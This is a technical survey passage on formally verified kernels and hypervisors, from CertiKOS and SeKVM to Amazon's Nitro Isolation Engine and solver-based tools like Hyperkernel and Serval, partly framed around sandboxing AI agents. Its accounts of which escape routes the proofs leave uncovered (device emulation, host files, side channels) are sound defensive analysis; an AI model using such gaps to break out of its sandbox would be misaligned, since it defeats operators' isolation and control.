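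The team never completed the proof. In a 2010 paper on a much smaller "baby hypervisor" from the same project, Alkassar and colleagues wrote that the verification of Hyper-V was still "being attempted". *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019) still gives the verified share as 20%, and notes that it covers function contracts and type invariants, not full functional correctness. That figure comes from the 2009 paper, so the final share may have been higher. Cohen and colleagues wrote during the project, so their account explains its slow progress but not why it ended.

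### One layer of CertiKOS

The Yale team's first kernel, mCertiKOS, ran on a single 32-bit x86 processor. *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) describes a version that can run Linux as a guest. It has about 3,000 lines of C and assembly, divided into 37 layers. Each layer's interface consists of an abstract state and a set of operations on it, and code in higher layers can use the layer only through this interface.

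The page allocator shows how this works. The kernel keeps an array, `AT`, with an entry for each of 2^20 pages of memory. An entry takes up eight bytes, with the page's type in the first four and a number in the last four that is 0 if the page is free. One small function changes that number:

```c
void at_set(uint i, uint b) { AT[i].u = b; }
```

The proof first shows that `at_set` stores `b` at byte 8*i* + 4 of the array. It then introduces an abstract map from page numbers to entries and shows that the store has the same effect as changing entry *i* of the map. The interface exposes the map and hides the array. In the model, higher layers have no permission to access `AT`, so they have to call `at_set` or the matching function `at_get`.

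The next layer adds the allocator itself, shown here in an equivalent but shorter form:

```c
uint palloc(uint nps) {
    for (uint i = 0; i < nps; i++)
        if (at_get(i) == 0) {
            at_set(i, 1);
            return i;
        }
    return nps;
}
```

The specification of `palloc` is a mathematical function on the map that returns the lowest-numbered free page and marks it as used. If no page is free, it returns `nps` and leaves the map unchanged. The proof needs the loop invariant that no page below *i* is free, but it no longer involves bytes or offsets. Several layers higher, the code that builds page tables can use `palloc` as a single step with this effect.

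Gu and colleagues call a specification deep if it fixes everything a caller could observe, so that any two correct implementations are interchangeable. "Returns some free page" would not be deep, because two correct allocators could return different pages and a caller could behave differently with each. Let *M* be the code of a layer, *L1* the interface below it and *L2* the interface it provides. The proof establishes contextual refinement:

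```
for every program P,
P and M together, running on L1, refine P running on L2
```

Since *P* can be any program, it can include all the layers above. The team can therefore chain the 37 proofs, from the system calls down to the hardware model.

The layers also have to fit together after compilation. The function that switches between threads has to be written in assembly because it changes the stack pointer in a way that C doesn't allow. CompCert's theorem covers only whole programs, so the team extended the compiler and its proof to individual functions that handwritten assembly can call.

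The base kernel took 9.5 person-months, plus two for linking and code extraction, and virtual machine support took another 1.5. Most lmbench benchmarks took less than twice as long as they would have without the hypervisor. About 470 lines remained unverified, including the start-up code, the program loader and `memcpy`. CompCert's memory model couldn't express the proof of `memcpy`, which does the same job as the `copy` function in the first section.

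### Locks and interleaving

*CertiKOS* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to multicore processors with a new kernel, mC2, of 6,500 lines of C and assembly. The kernel uses fine-grained locking, in which separate locks protect separate data, so one core can update a queue while another allocates memory.

One of its locks works like the numbered tickets at a shop counter. To acquire the lock, a core takes the next ticket in a single atomic instruction and waits until the "now serving" number matches. To release it, the core adds 1 to that number. The proof represents each operation on shared data as an event in a log. If core 2 holds the lock with ticket 4 when core 1 arrives, the log might read:

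```
core 1 takes ticket 5
core 1 reads "now serving 4"
core 2 releases the lock
core 1 reads "now serving 5"
core 1 enters
```

To verify core 1's code, the team replaces the other cores with an environment context, a function that takes the log so far and returns the events that the others add next. The team can then treat core 1's code as a sequential program that calls this function at certain points. The proof covers every environment context that follows stated rules, such as that a core holding the lock releases it within *m* of its steps. If the hardware also runs each core at least once every *n* steps, core 1 waits for at most *n* × *m* × (number of cores) passes of its loop. The team separately proves that core 2's code follows the rules assumed in core 1's proof, and vice versa, and a composition theorem combines the results.

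On real hardware, other cores can act between any two of a core's instructions, so the model would have to consult the environment context before each one. To avoid this, the model gives a core its own copy of a block of shared data when the core acquires the lock, and takes the copy back on release. A core that uses a block without holding it gets stuck in the model. Proving that the kernel never gets stuck therefore shows that two cores never make conflicting, unprotected accesses to the same data. The model then has to consider other cores only at atomic operations and when a core acquires or releases a block, and higher layers can treat a whole locked update as one step.

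While working on the proof, the team found a bug that its tests had missed. An early version of the lock made a core wait only while the "now serving" number was less than the core's ticket. Tickets are 32-bit numbers, so after 2^32 − 1 they wrap round to 0. No number is less than 0, so a core with ticket 0 would enter immediately, even if another core held the lock. The team also found that a synchronisation queue in a popular operating systems textbook could leave a thread asleep forever. mC2's proof rules this out for system calls by showing that they all eventually return.

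Gu and colleagues reported in 2019 that adding concurrency took about two person-years, on top of two for the sequential kernel. The work required about 5,000 lines of additional specifications, 40,000 of supporting definitions and lemmas, and 50,000 of proof scripts, in total about 15 lines for each line of the kernel. With a single core, the ticket lock added 34 processor cycles. A Linux guest ran most of the larger benchmarks about as fast on mC2 as on KVM, but mC2 was slower for work involving many files because its disk driver buffered data poorly.

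### Carrying noninterference down to assembly

A functionally correct allocator can still leak information to user programs. `palloc` always returns the lowest free page, so a process that could see physical page numbers could work out how much memory others were using. *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs* (Costanzo, Shao and Gu, 2016) proves that mCertiKOS, with some changes to the kernel, prevents such leaks between processes.

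The observation function `O(u, s)` gives everything that process *u* may observe in state *s*. This includes the process's registers, output, remaining memory quota and the contents of its virtual memory, but not the physical addresses behind that memory. The function can also return a value computed from the state, so its definition can specify what information is declassified. For example, if a company lets Alice learn only the average of two salaries, her observation is that average.

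The security condition for the system call specifications is step consistency. Two states *s* and *t* are indistinguishable to *u* when `O(u, s) = O(u, t)`.

The code doesn't satisfy this condition at every instruction. For example, while the kernel handles a page fault, a register briefly holds the physical address of the new page, which depends on what other processes have allocated. Costanzo and colleagues therefore compared the output of whole executions at the assembly level. Two runs that start from states indistinguishable to *u* must produce the same output for *u*. The proof carries over from the specifications because the assembly model is deterministic, which avoids the refinement paradox, and because the relation between the levels preserves indistinguishability.

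The proof also uncovered leaks in the original kernel. The kernel gave each new process the lowest unused ID, so if Alice's first child received ID 7 and her next received ID 10, she could infer that other users had started two processes in between. The fix gives each process its own block of IDs for its children. With a limit of three children per process, for example, process 1's children get IDs 4 to 6 and process 2's get 7 to 9. The kernel also leaked information through CR2, the register that holds the address that caused the last page fault, because it didn't clear the register when it switched processes. The team added an instruction to do so.

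The security proof took 6,285 lines of Coq and is limited to confidentiality on a single processor, for a kernel that switches processes only when the running one gives up its turn. The team disabled messages between processes, and none of the operations in the proof runs a virtual machine. The proof doesn't cover mC2 either. Gu and colleagues state that this work can't handle concurrency with shared memory. An operator running agents on mC2 would have a proof that the kernel follows its specification, but no noninterference theorem for that specification.

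The assumption about user programs is a more serious problem for hostile code, because the theorem applies only if every instruction a program executes has a defined meaning in the model. The model leaves out `RDTSC`, for example, which reads the processor's cycle counter and can reveal how long other processes have run. Costanzo and colleagues call the requirement "quite a heavyweight assumption" because user programs are supposed to be arbitrary. The proofs for mCertiKOS and mC2 also exclude programs that get stuck in the model, whereas seL4's proofs cover any user program. Costanzo and colleagues planned a broader model, in which an ordinary user instruction could only change registers, access the process's own memory or trap into the kernel. The kernel would also make `RDTSC` trap.

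### Retrofitting a proof or designing for one

| | Hyper-V with VCC | CertiKOS (mC2) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel size | 105,000 lines | 6,500 lines |
| Coverage | About 20% in June 2009 | All except boot code, the program loader and some drivers |
| Property | Function contracts and data invariants | System calls follow their specification and return |
| Other threads | May change shared data within its invariants | An environment context supplies their events |
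| Trusted tools | VCC, Z3 and the C compiler | Coq's proof checker and the assembler |

Only the CertiKOS proof was finished, probably more because of Hyper-V's size and optimisations than because of layering. Hyper-V also had about 20 layers, with almost no calls from lower layers to higher ones. The Yale team could change the kernel when a proof ran into trouble, as it did with process IDs, while the engineers verifying Hyper-V had to work with the code Microsoft was shipping. But VCC could work on one function of an existing product at a time, and the engineers hoped that Hyper-V's developers would eventually maintain the annotations. The CertiKOS method requires code in a subset of C and a specification for every layer, so it takes a lot of work to apply to an existing hypervisor.

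Both methods assume a simplified memory model in which all cores see writes in a single order, but an x86 core can briefly hold back its own writes before other cores see them. Cohen and colleagues had worked out conditions under which this difference doesn't matter, but VCC didn't yet check those conditions. Gu and colleagues believed that their proof would still hold under x86's memory behaviour, but had not formalised the argument.

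VCC outlasted the Hyper-V effort. *Verifying the Microsoft Hyper-V Hypervisor with VCC* (Leinenbach and Santen, 2009) lists the commercial microkernel PikeOS as VCC's other main application, and Microsoft later released VCC's source code for non-commercial use. Hyper-V now isolates model-written code on Azure, but no proof of it has been completed.

mC2 ran on an unmanned ground vehicle, where it hosted three Linux guests, and the CertiKOS team published instructions for compiling its proof framework and examples from the kernel. Other researchers have since redone a version of the CertiKOS proof with an SMT solver. The layered approach also reached a widely used hypervisor in SeKVM, a modified version of Linux's KVM. Its abstract, listed on the research portal CPS-VO, reports a proof in Coq that it protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data on multiprocessor hardware.

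## A small verified core under a large hypervisor

SeKVM keeps nearly all of KVM's code, but only a small part of it is verified. The unverified part no longer controls the hardware that isolates virtual machines from each other, so it can't break that isolation. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, which has run on all servers with the company's Graviton5 processor since June 2026, has the same design. So does pKVM, Google's hypervisor for Android.

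### Moving isolation into a core

A hypervisor schedules guests, allocates memory, emulates devices and moves virtual machines between servers. Little of this work requires access to a guest's data. Isolation depends mainly on the second-stage page tables, the IOMMU's tables and the register values saved when a guest stops running. The design puts the code that controls these into a small core that runs in the processor's hypervisor mode. The rest of the hypervisor runs in a less privileged mode and has to call the core for any operation on a guest.

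Li, Koh and Nieh split KVM this way in *Protecting Cloud Virtual Machines from Commodity Hypervisor and Host Operating System Exploits* (2019) but didn't verify the result. Their group at Columbia University added the proof in 2021 and named the system SeKVM. Its core, KCore, runs at EL2 on Arm processors. The rest, KServ, includes the host's entire Linux kernel and runs at EL1, the level where guest kernels run. KCore gives KServ a second-stage page table too, so KServ can reach only the memory that KCore maps for it.

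Suppose a script's virtual machine uses the guest address 0x9000 for the first time, so the second-stage table has no entry for it:

1. The processor traps into KCore. KCore saves the guest's registers in its own memory, loads KServ's registers and switches to KServ.
2. KServ chooses a free page of physical memory, say the one at 0x52000. It proposes this page to KCore in a hypercall, the hypervisor's equivalent of a system call.
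3. KCore checks that the page belongs to KServ, that no device assigned to KServ or another guest can reach it, and that 0x9000 is still unmapped.
4. KCore removes the page from KServ's table, records the guest as its owner and adds it to the guest's table.
5. KCore restores the guest's registers, and the guest retries the access.

If an attacker controls KServ and proposes a page that belongs to another guest, KCore rejects it. But KServ can withhold a page or stop scheduling the guest, so the design doesn't protect availability.

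Step 4 also has to account for the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), in which each processor core keeps recent address translations. Removing a table entry doesn't remove copies of it from the TLBs, so KCore has to flush them, and it must do so at the right moment. The table shows who can reach the page at 0x52000 after each operation, starting when only KServ can:

| Order | Operation | Through page tables | Through TLBs |
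|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Remove KServ's entry | Nobody | KServ |
| | Flush the TLBs | Nobody | Nobody |
| | Add the guest's entry | Guest | Guest |
| Wrong | Flush the TLBs | KServ | KServ |
| | Remove KServ's entry | Nobody | KServ |
| | Add the guest's entry | Guest | KServ and guest |

Flushing first doesn't help, because another core can immediately reload the old entry. *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) detects such mistakes by comparing the two columns. With consecutive repeats removed, the correct order gives "KServ, nobody, guest" in both columns, but the wrong order gives "KServ, KServ and guest" in the TLB column, so the proof fails.

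When a guest gives up a page, KCore fills it with zeros before anyone else can use it. The zeros may at first exist only in the processor's cache, so a malicious guest that receives the page could turn off caching for it and read the previous owner's data from main memory. KCore therefore also flushes the zeros to main memory, and the proof's hardware model includes caches so that the proof can cover this step.

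### Verifying SeKVM

In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues make small changes to an existing system so that a proof about a small core establishes a property of the whole, an approach they call microverification. Linux and KVM together have more than 2 million lines of code. KCore, the verified core, has 3,800, plus about 10,000 lines from HACL*, a cryptographic library with its own proofs. The team changed about 1,500 lines of the existing KVM code. Restructuring KVM took one person-year, and the proof took two.

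The proof divides KCore into 34 layers, much like CertiKOS, but the CertiKOS method needed a correction. Consider this faulty update to a guest's table, simplified from an example in the paper:

```c
lock(vm);
store(entry, 0x53000);   /* another guest's page */
store(entry, 0x52000);   /* the right page */
unlock(vm);
```

The CertiKOS proof treats an update made under the lock as one step, so code that stores the wrong page, 0x53000, and then the right one, 0x52000, would be equivalent to code that stores only the right one. But a guest can have several virtual processors, and another core's memory management unit reads the table without taking the lock, so it could use the wrong entry between the two stores. Li and colleagues therefore list the values that other cores could see during an update. The specification allows only the old value and then 0x52000, and their refinement proof fails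 for any code that exposes other values, as the faulty code does with 0x53000.

Li and colleagues then prove noninterference for the top layer's specification. Each virtual machine's private data includes its registers and the contents of its pages. The theorem covers any behavior by KServ and the other virtual machines, so it still holds if an attacker takes over the host's Linux kernel.

That guarantee is useful for a service running agents, but it protects only data inside virtual machines. If a script escapes its virtual machine through a bug in KServ's device emulation and takes over the host kernel, it still can't read other customers' virtual machines, but it can read any password or log that the operator keeps in the host's ordinary files. An operator who wants the proof to cover such data has to put it in a separate virtual machine.

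The team found most of the bugs during the noninterference proof, and some were also in the 2019 implementation. One involved 2-megabyte pages, each made up of 512 ordinary pages. KCore checked who owned the first ordinary page but not the other 511, so KServ could have kept access to a guest's memory. A refinement proof alone could have missed this bug, because a specification can contain the same mistake as the code.

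### Releasing data deliberately

KServ provides a guest's disk and network, so the guest must share some data with it. In SeKVM, the guest encrypts the data, puts it in a page and makes a `grant` hypercall to give KServ access. Strict noninterference forbids this, because two runs with different secrets produce different encrypted data, and KServ can see the difference.

Li and colleagues handle this declassification with data oracles. When KServ reads a shared page, the proof replaces the real contents with the next number from a function that depends only on KServ's state. KServ therefore reads the same number in two runs that look the same to it, whatever the guest encrypted. The function can return any value, so the proof covers everything KServ might read. If the runs still differ for KServ, the data must have leaked some other way, and the proof fails.

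Oracles stand in for three kinds of data that a guest releases: the pages it shares, the register values it sends to emulated devices, and its requests to start or stop virtual processors. Other oracles stand in for KServ's scheduling decisions, its choice of pages, and the contents of those pages.

This method doesn't limit how much data a guest can release. Li and colleagues assume that guests encrypt their input and output and don't reveal their own secrets. A hostile script may break both assumptions.

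### Performance and assumptions

On an eight-core Arm server, a hypercall that did no work took 3,720 processor cycles under SeKVM, 28% more than the 2,896 it took under ordinary KVM. Other basic operations took 17–27% longer. Most applications ran about as fast as under KVM and less than 10% slower than without a hypervisor. The worst case was sending large amounts of data over the network, because the guest's driver had to make a `grant` call for every packet.

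Much of this speed came from keeping KVM's features. When the team turned off the part of KVM that handles network traffic inside the host kernel, some network workloads ran less than half as fast. Turning off large pages added 35–50% to the overhead of three other benchmarks.

The proof depends on the hardware model, the compiler and Coq being correct, and on the system starting in a good state. It doesn't cover side channels. The team verified the C and the handwritten assembly separately, because no verified compiler for multiprocessor Arm code existed to connect the two proofs. The HACL* proofs are in another language and aren't connected to the other two either.

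Like the CertiKOS proof, SeKVM's assumes that all cores see writes to memory in a single order, which Arm processors don't guarantee. KCore's locks include barriers, which stop memory accesses from moving outside the locked section. Li and colleagues state that this is enough for their results to hold on Arm, but leave the proof out of the paper. The argument is harder for page tables, because the memory management unit reads them without taking a lock.

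Suppose KCore writes an entry in a new lower-level table and then links that table into the level above. Another core might see the link before the entry. If the table was empty before the write, that core finds no translation and faults, which is harmless. *Formal Verification of a Multiprocessor Hypervisor on Arm Relaxed Memory Hardware* (Tao, Yao and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this into a condition that another core must get the old translation, the new one or a fault, whatever order the writes appear in. The paper proves that SeKVM satisfies this and several similar conditions, so its security theorem also holds under Arm's weaker memory ordering.

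### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor has isolated customers' virtual machines since 2017, but it also contains device drivers and business logic, and its developers hadn't planned to verify it. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, AWS moved the isolation logic into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and removed the hypervisor's privileges. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when they run. The engine checks each request that would affect a guest before carrying it out.

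AWS wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust without features that are hard to reason about, such as traits and dynamic dispatch (choosing at run time which function to call). The team defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle/HOL and gave each function a contract. The proofs show that each function finishes and meets its postcondition whenever its precondition holds. This also rules out memory errors and panics, in which Rust stops a program after an error.

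The contracts use separation logic. In this logic, `A * B` means that memory can be divided into two parts that don't overlap, one satisfying `A` and the other satisfying `B`. Its most useful rule for isolation is the frame rule:

```
if code turns A into A',
then it turns A * B into A' * B
```

A contract for a function that changes one page-table entry therefore needs to mention only that entry. The frame rule guarantees that everything else stays the same, which the contract for `copy` in the first section had to state explicitly.

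To check a function, the team's tools work backwards from its postcondition to its weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that guarantees the result. This small function finds the end of a region of memory:

```rust
fn end_of(base: u64, len: u64) -> u64 {
    let end = base + len;
    assert!(end <= LIMIT);
    end
}
```

Suppose the postcondition is that the function returns `base + len`. The last line is correct if `end` has that value. `end` must also be at most `LIMIT`, because the assertion panics otherwise, and the addition mustn't overflow 64 bits. The weakest precondition is therefore that the true sum of `base` and `len` is at most `LIMIT`, which also rules out overflow. If a hypercall supplies the two numbers, the engine has to check them before calling `end_of`, and the proof has to show that the check guarantees the precondition.

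AWS Labs' *Theory Shallow_Separation_Logic.Weakest_Precondition* contains the rules for these calculations, one for each basic construct in μRust, and proves them from the language's definition. It is part of AutoCorrode, the verification library that AWS released as open source in 2025.

For the security theorems, the team wrote a more abstract specification in which each hypercall is a single step, and proved that the detailed contracts refine it. The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference that permits certain releases of information, so its strength depends on how narrowly AWS defines those releases. According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the integrity theorem shows that an operation on one virtual machine doesn't change the private state of another.

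### What the Nitro proof covers

The Isabelle/HOL models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 in 2026. Mulligan wrote in the December announcement that the proof covered "all operations", but a later conference abstract by Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) gives a narrower list:

| Part of the engine | Covered by the proof |
|---|---|
| Core hypercalls for managing virtual machines | Yes |
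| Guest power management | Yes |
| Various utility hypercalls | Yes |
| Handling of aborts, such as failed memory accesses | Partly |
| Management of PCI devices | Not yet |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Not yet |

The later list is probably the better guide, because it names specific gaps. Saidi similarly says that the verified hypercalls are only those that start, run and tear down a virtual machine. He also calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but the proof covers only part of the engine and none of the much larger hypervisor above it.

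The missing device code matters for agents because EC2 virtual machines use PCI devices for their disks and network connections. If the engine gave a device access to the wrong memory, one customer's data could reach another customer even if all the proved hypercalls were correct. An agent in a Nitro Sandbox runs on top of the engine only on a Graviton5 instance.

AWS sets out the proof's assumptions in a white paper. Two of them, according to Saidi, are that the Rust compiler is correct and that the hardware behaves as expected. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* says the verification also depends on specifications of the Graviton5 architecture, the Rust code and the security properties. If any of these is wrong, the theorem could hold for the model but not for the server. AWS looked for such errors by generating runnable programs from some of the specifications and using them in conformance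 tests.

Locks need separate proofs because many cores run the engine at once. Mulligan reports that the team proved the locks and barriers correct with Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and Verus, a verifier for Rust. Those results can be combined with the Isabelle/HOL proof only if all three tools use compatible contracts for the locks. AWS addresses side channels mainly through how it allocates hardware. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, customers' virtual machines never share a core's threads or its first two levels of cache.

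Outsiders can inspect the method more easily than the proof. AutoCorrode is public, and Wilson (2026) describes the white paper, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, as open for public review. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) offered exercises based on examples from the project. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that customers would get access to the code and proofs, but at the June launch Saidi still described third-party access as a plan. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System in 2023, before AWS introduced the Isolation Engine.

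This makes the Nitro proof harder to evaluate than seL4's, which anyone can download and run. Isabelle can recheck a proof of this size quickly. Amazon Science reports that an earlier version, of about 250,000 lines, took half an hour on a laptop. But an outside reviewer would need the proof files to do this, and would also have to read the specifications to see whether the proved properties are the ones customers need.

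### pKVM: running the specification as a test

Android's pKVM also puts a small core at EL2 and the host's Linux kernel at EL1. In *Ghost in the Android Shell*, Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025) wrote a precise specification for pKVM and used it for testing instead of proof. The specification serves as a test oracle, a program that calculates the correct result of each operation for tests to compare with the actual result.

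When the test version of pKVM receives a request to map the page at 0x52000, it first converts the real page tables into a simple record of who can access each page. The specification then calculates what this record should look like after the request: the page should move from the host to the guest, and nothing else should change. Once pKVM has handled the request, the test builds a new record from the tables and reports any difference from the calculated one. Because several cores can change the tables at once, pKVM records each part of the state when a core takes or releases the lock protecting that part.

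The method found several critical bugs in pKVM. It takes much less work than a proof, since nobody has to find invariants or prove every function correct, and developers can write the specification in C.

But the oracle checks only the requests that the tests make. It would catch SeKVM's large-page bug, for example, only if a test proposed a large page in which a page other than the first belonged to a guest. It also examines one run at a time, so it can show that a page went to the wrong guest but can't establish noninterference.

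## Automating the proofs with solvers and language models

An SMT solver can check a kernel against its specification for every possible request without anyone writing a proof. This works if the code that handles each request takes a limited number of steps. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington designed a kernel to meet this condition.

### One formula per system call

Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) built *Hyperkernel* by redesigning the system calls of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, so that none needs an unbounded loop. They call the method push-button verification because the developer writes only the code, a specification and a few invariants, and the tool then verifies the code automatically.

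Their main example is `dup`. Unix programs refer to open files by small integers called file descriptors, and `dup(oldfd)` creates a second descriptor for the same file. The Unix standard requires this to be the lowest unused number, so the kernel has to search a table, and the search takes longer in a larger table. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the new number itself and the kernel only checks that it is free. In simplified form:

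```c
int dup(int oldfd, int newfd) {
    if (!is_open(oldfd) || !is_free(newfd))
        return -1;
    int f = table[current][oldfd];
    table[current][newfd] = f;
    refcount[f]++;
    return 0;
}
```

`refcount` records how many descriptors refer to each file, so that the kernel knows when nobody is using it.

The tool analyses this code by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. It sets `oldfd` to *X* and `newfd` to *Y*, leaves the contents of the tables unknown, and follows both sides of every branch. The result is a finite formula for the state after the call. If *X* is open and *Y* is free, *Y* now refers to *X*'s file and the file's count is one higher. Otherwise, nothing has changed. The specification, written in Python, produces another formula, and the solver Z3 searches for a difference between them:

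```
find a state and values of X and Y for which
the code and the specification start in matching states
but end in states that do not match
```

If no counterexample exists, the code refines the specification for this call. The tool also checks that the call preserves the kernel's invariants, for example, that `current` is always a valid process number.

In an example from Nelson and colleagues, the programmer forgets the line `refcount[f]++`, and Z3 returns a counterexample in which process 32 calls `dup(1, 0)` while descriptor 1 is the only one that refers to file 1. The specification raises the file's reference count to 2, but the code leaves it at 1. If the process then closed one descriptor, the kernel would treat the file as unused while the other descriptor still referred to it.

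Hyperkernel has 50 system calls and other trap handlers, and Z3 verifies them all in about 15 minutes on eight cores. Raising the maximum number of memory pages a hundredfold did not noticeably change the verification time, because each handler touches only a fixed number of them. Once the supporting libraries existed, one of the researchers could verify a new system call within an hour.

The team also had Z3 check the specification against short general properties, such as that each file's reference count equals the number of descriptors that refer to it and that a process can modify only its own pages. These checks exposed three bugs in the specification. In one, both the specification and the code let a program reclaim an IOMMU's page tables while a device was still using them.

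### The price of removing loops

Nelson and colleagues had to move a lot of work out of the kernel. A program must choose each page it wants and free its pages one call at a time. User libraries build `fork`, which copies a process, and `exec`, which loads a new program, from smaller calls. The kernel runs on one core and doesn't support threads or memory shared between processes. seL4's revocation wouldn't fit this design because it may have to follow a tree of capabilities of any size.

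To simplify the proof further, Hyperkernel uses the processor's virtualization features to run each process as a guest, and keeps the kernel in a separate address space. As a result, a minimal system call takes 490 cycles, compared with 125 on Linux. The tool checks LLVM's intermediate representation, which the compiler produces partway through compilation, so the TCB includes the rest of the compiler. It also includes Z3, the start-up code and the assembly that saves and restores registers.

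### Leaks in the interface itself

Hyperkernel's proof of memory isolation doesn't rule out two programs communicating through the results of system calls. Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues extended the method to noninterference in *Nickel* (2018). Z3 can't handle action sequences of every length, so they proved once in Coq that a version of the unwinding conditions implies noninterference. Z3 then only needs to check those conditions for each operation.

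One of their examples is a system call that reports the status of a memory page. It returns the error "no such page" if the page is free and "access denied" if another thread owns it. Suppose the policy forbids thread A from sending anything to thread B. A can still send one bit by allocating page 7 or leaving it free, and B can read the bit by checking which error the call returns for page 7.

No implementation can fix this leak, because the specification requires the two different errors. Nickel reports such a leak as a pair of states that look the same to B but produce different outputs. The developers then have to change the interface, for example by first checking whether B is allowed to learn anything about the page and always returning the same error if it isn't.

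The team deliberately added this leak and several others to the specification of their NiStar kernel, and Nickel found a counterexample for each. It also rediscovered three known leaks in ARINC 653, a standard for avionics operating systems. Verifying NiStar took one researcher six weeks, and Z3 takes 72 minutes on four cores to check it. The team found that the slowest part of using Nickel was deciding which parts of the state each thread can observe. Nickel doesn't cover timing or concurrent code, and the specification must determine every choice the kernel makes.

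### From an interpreter to a verifier

Kernels also contain assembly code, which neither tool could check. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval*, solved this with an interpreter, a program that reads machine instructions one at a time and updates a record of the registers and memory. They wrote it in Rosette, a language that can run ordinary programs on symbols, so the interpreter produces formulas instead of numbers and becomes a verifier for the instruction set it interprets. The RISC-V verifier is about 1,000 lines long.

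These two instructions come from their example for a toy processor:

```
0: sltz a1, a0    ; a1 = 1 if a0 < 0, otherwise 0
1: bnez a1, 4     ; go to line 4 if a1 is not 0
```

If `a0` holds the symbol *X*, then `a1` becomes "1 if *X* < 0, otherwise 0", and the next line to run becomes "4 if *X* < 0, otherwise 2". Serval splits the expression for the next line into two cases, each with a definite line number. A verifier that used the whole expression to look up the next instruction would consider every instruction in the program.

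To test the method on systems not designed for it, the team ported the single-processor version of CertiKOS and the enclave monitor Komodo to RISC-V. Komodo's developers had verified it in annotated Arm assembly, but the port used their unverified C prototype, which lacked some features. Each port took about four person-weeks, partly because the team could reuse the existing designs and specifications.

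The refinement proofs cover the binaries that GCC produced, including the boot code and handwritten assembly. At `-O2`, checking them took 133 seconds for CertiKOS and 289 for Komodo. Without verification optimisations such as the case split, neither check finished within two hours. seL4's translation validation had failed on some loops at this compiler optimisation level, but these monitors have only about 2,000 lines each and no unbounded loops.

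Serval couldn't express either system's original noninterference theorem, because both theorems treat any number of steps by other programs as a single action. The team instead proved conditions on individual steps, and doing so exposed a leak in CertiKOS. The kernel handed out the IDs in each process's block in order, so a child could tell from its ID how many siblings had come before it. The original theorem permitted this flow from parent to child. In the port, the parent chooses the child's ID instead. The proofs don't cover attacks by devices, since RISC-V had no IOMMU at the time.

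Nelson and colleagues also found 18 new bugs in existing systems. Fifteen were in Linux's compilers for BPF, a language for small programs that users can load into the kernel.

### Loops with annotations

The standard version of `dup` is still verifiable if the developer supplies a loop invariant. Verus, which AWS also used for its engine's locks, lets Rust developers write these invariants and function contracts next to the code. A search for the lowest free descriptor looks roughly like this:

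```rust
fn lowest_free(table: &Vec<u32>) -> (fd: usize)
    ensures
        fd <= table.len(),
        fd < table.len() ==> table[fd as int] == FREE,
        forall|j: int| 0 <= j < fd ==> table[j] != FREE,
{
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < table.len() && table[i] != FREE
        invariant
            i <= table.len(),
            forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> table[j] != FREE,
        decreases table.len() - i,
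    {
        i += 1;
    }
    i
}
```

The solver checks this invariant the same way it checks the one for `copy` in the first section, with the `ensures` conditions as the postcondition. The `decreases` line gives a quantity that shrinks on each pass, which proves that the loop ends. Neither proof depends on the size of the table. Verus removes the annotations before compilation.

VCC used much the same method for Hyper-V's C code, but Rust code is easier for a solver to verify. Outside blocks marked `unsafe`, Rust's compiler guarantees that while one part of a program is changing data, no other part holds a reference to it. The solver therefore doesn't have to check whether writing through one pointer changes data reached through another. Verus also lets developers represent permission to use a page or register as a variable that exists only in the proof. Rust's ordinary rules then prevent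 two threads from holding the same permission at once.

Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024), in *VeriSMo*, used Verus for a security module that runs inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors. The hardware encrypts the machine's memory, and the module has to protect its secrets from both the guest's operating system and a hostile hypervisor, which can interrupt it at any time. While verifying the module, the team found that the two attackers could cooperate to steal its key:

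1. The guest asks the module to share one of its pages with the hypervisor, and the module marks the page as no longer private.
2. The hypervisor remaps the guest's page address to the physical page that holds the module's key.
3. The guest asks to make its page private again. The module agrees and gives the guest access to the key.

The fix is to clear the page before giving the guest access. AMD's own security module had the same flaw, which AMD fixed after Zhou and colleagues reported it in May 2023. Their proofs still assume that Verus, the Rust compiler, a separately verified cryptographic library and their model of AMD's hardware are correct.

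Flux, another solver-based verifier for Rust, attaches conditions to types. For example, a function's type can require an address below the start of the kernel's memory, and the solver then checks every call to that function. *TickTock* describes how researchers used Flux on Tock, an operating system for microcontrollers. Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put the number of computers the system secures at 10 million in the title of their paper, *Tock*. Tock isolates applications with a memory protection unit, which sets permissions for a few regions of memory and is simpler than hardware that uses page tables.

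The work on Tock uncovered several bugs that broke isolation, many of which would have let a malicious application take over the whole system. The researchers then redesigned parts of the kernel in a fork called TickTock and verified process isolation on all of Tock's supported Armv7-M platforms and three RISC-V ones. The project's code repository, PLSysSec's *TickTock*, links to separate proofs in the proof assistant Lean that deal with problems in the SMT solving.

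### What the proofs cost

The original seL4 proof needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and the multicore CertiKOS kernel needed about 15 lines of specification and proof per line. The solver-based projects needed far fewer:

| System | Tool | Lines of specification and proof per line of code | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperkernel | Z3 | 0.2 | 15 minutes on 8 cores |
| CertiKOS port | Serval | 0.4 | Under 3 minutes |
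| Komodo port | Serval | 0.6 | 13 minutes |
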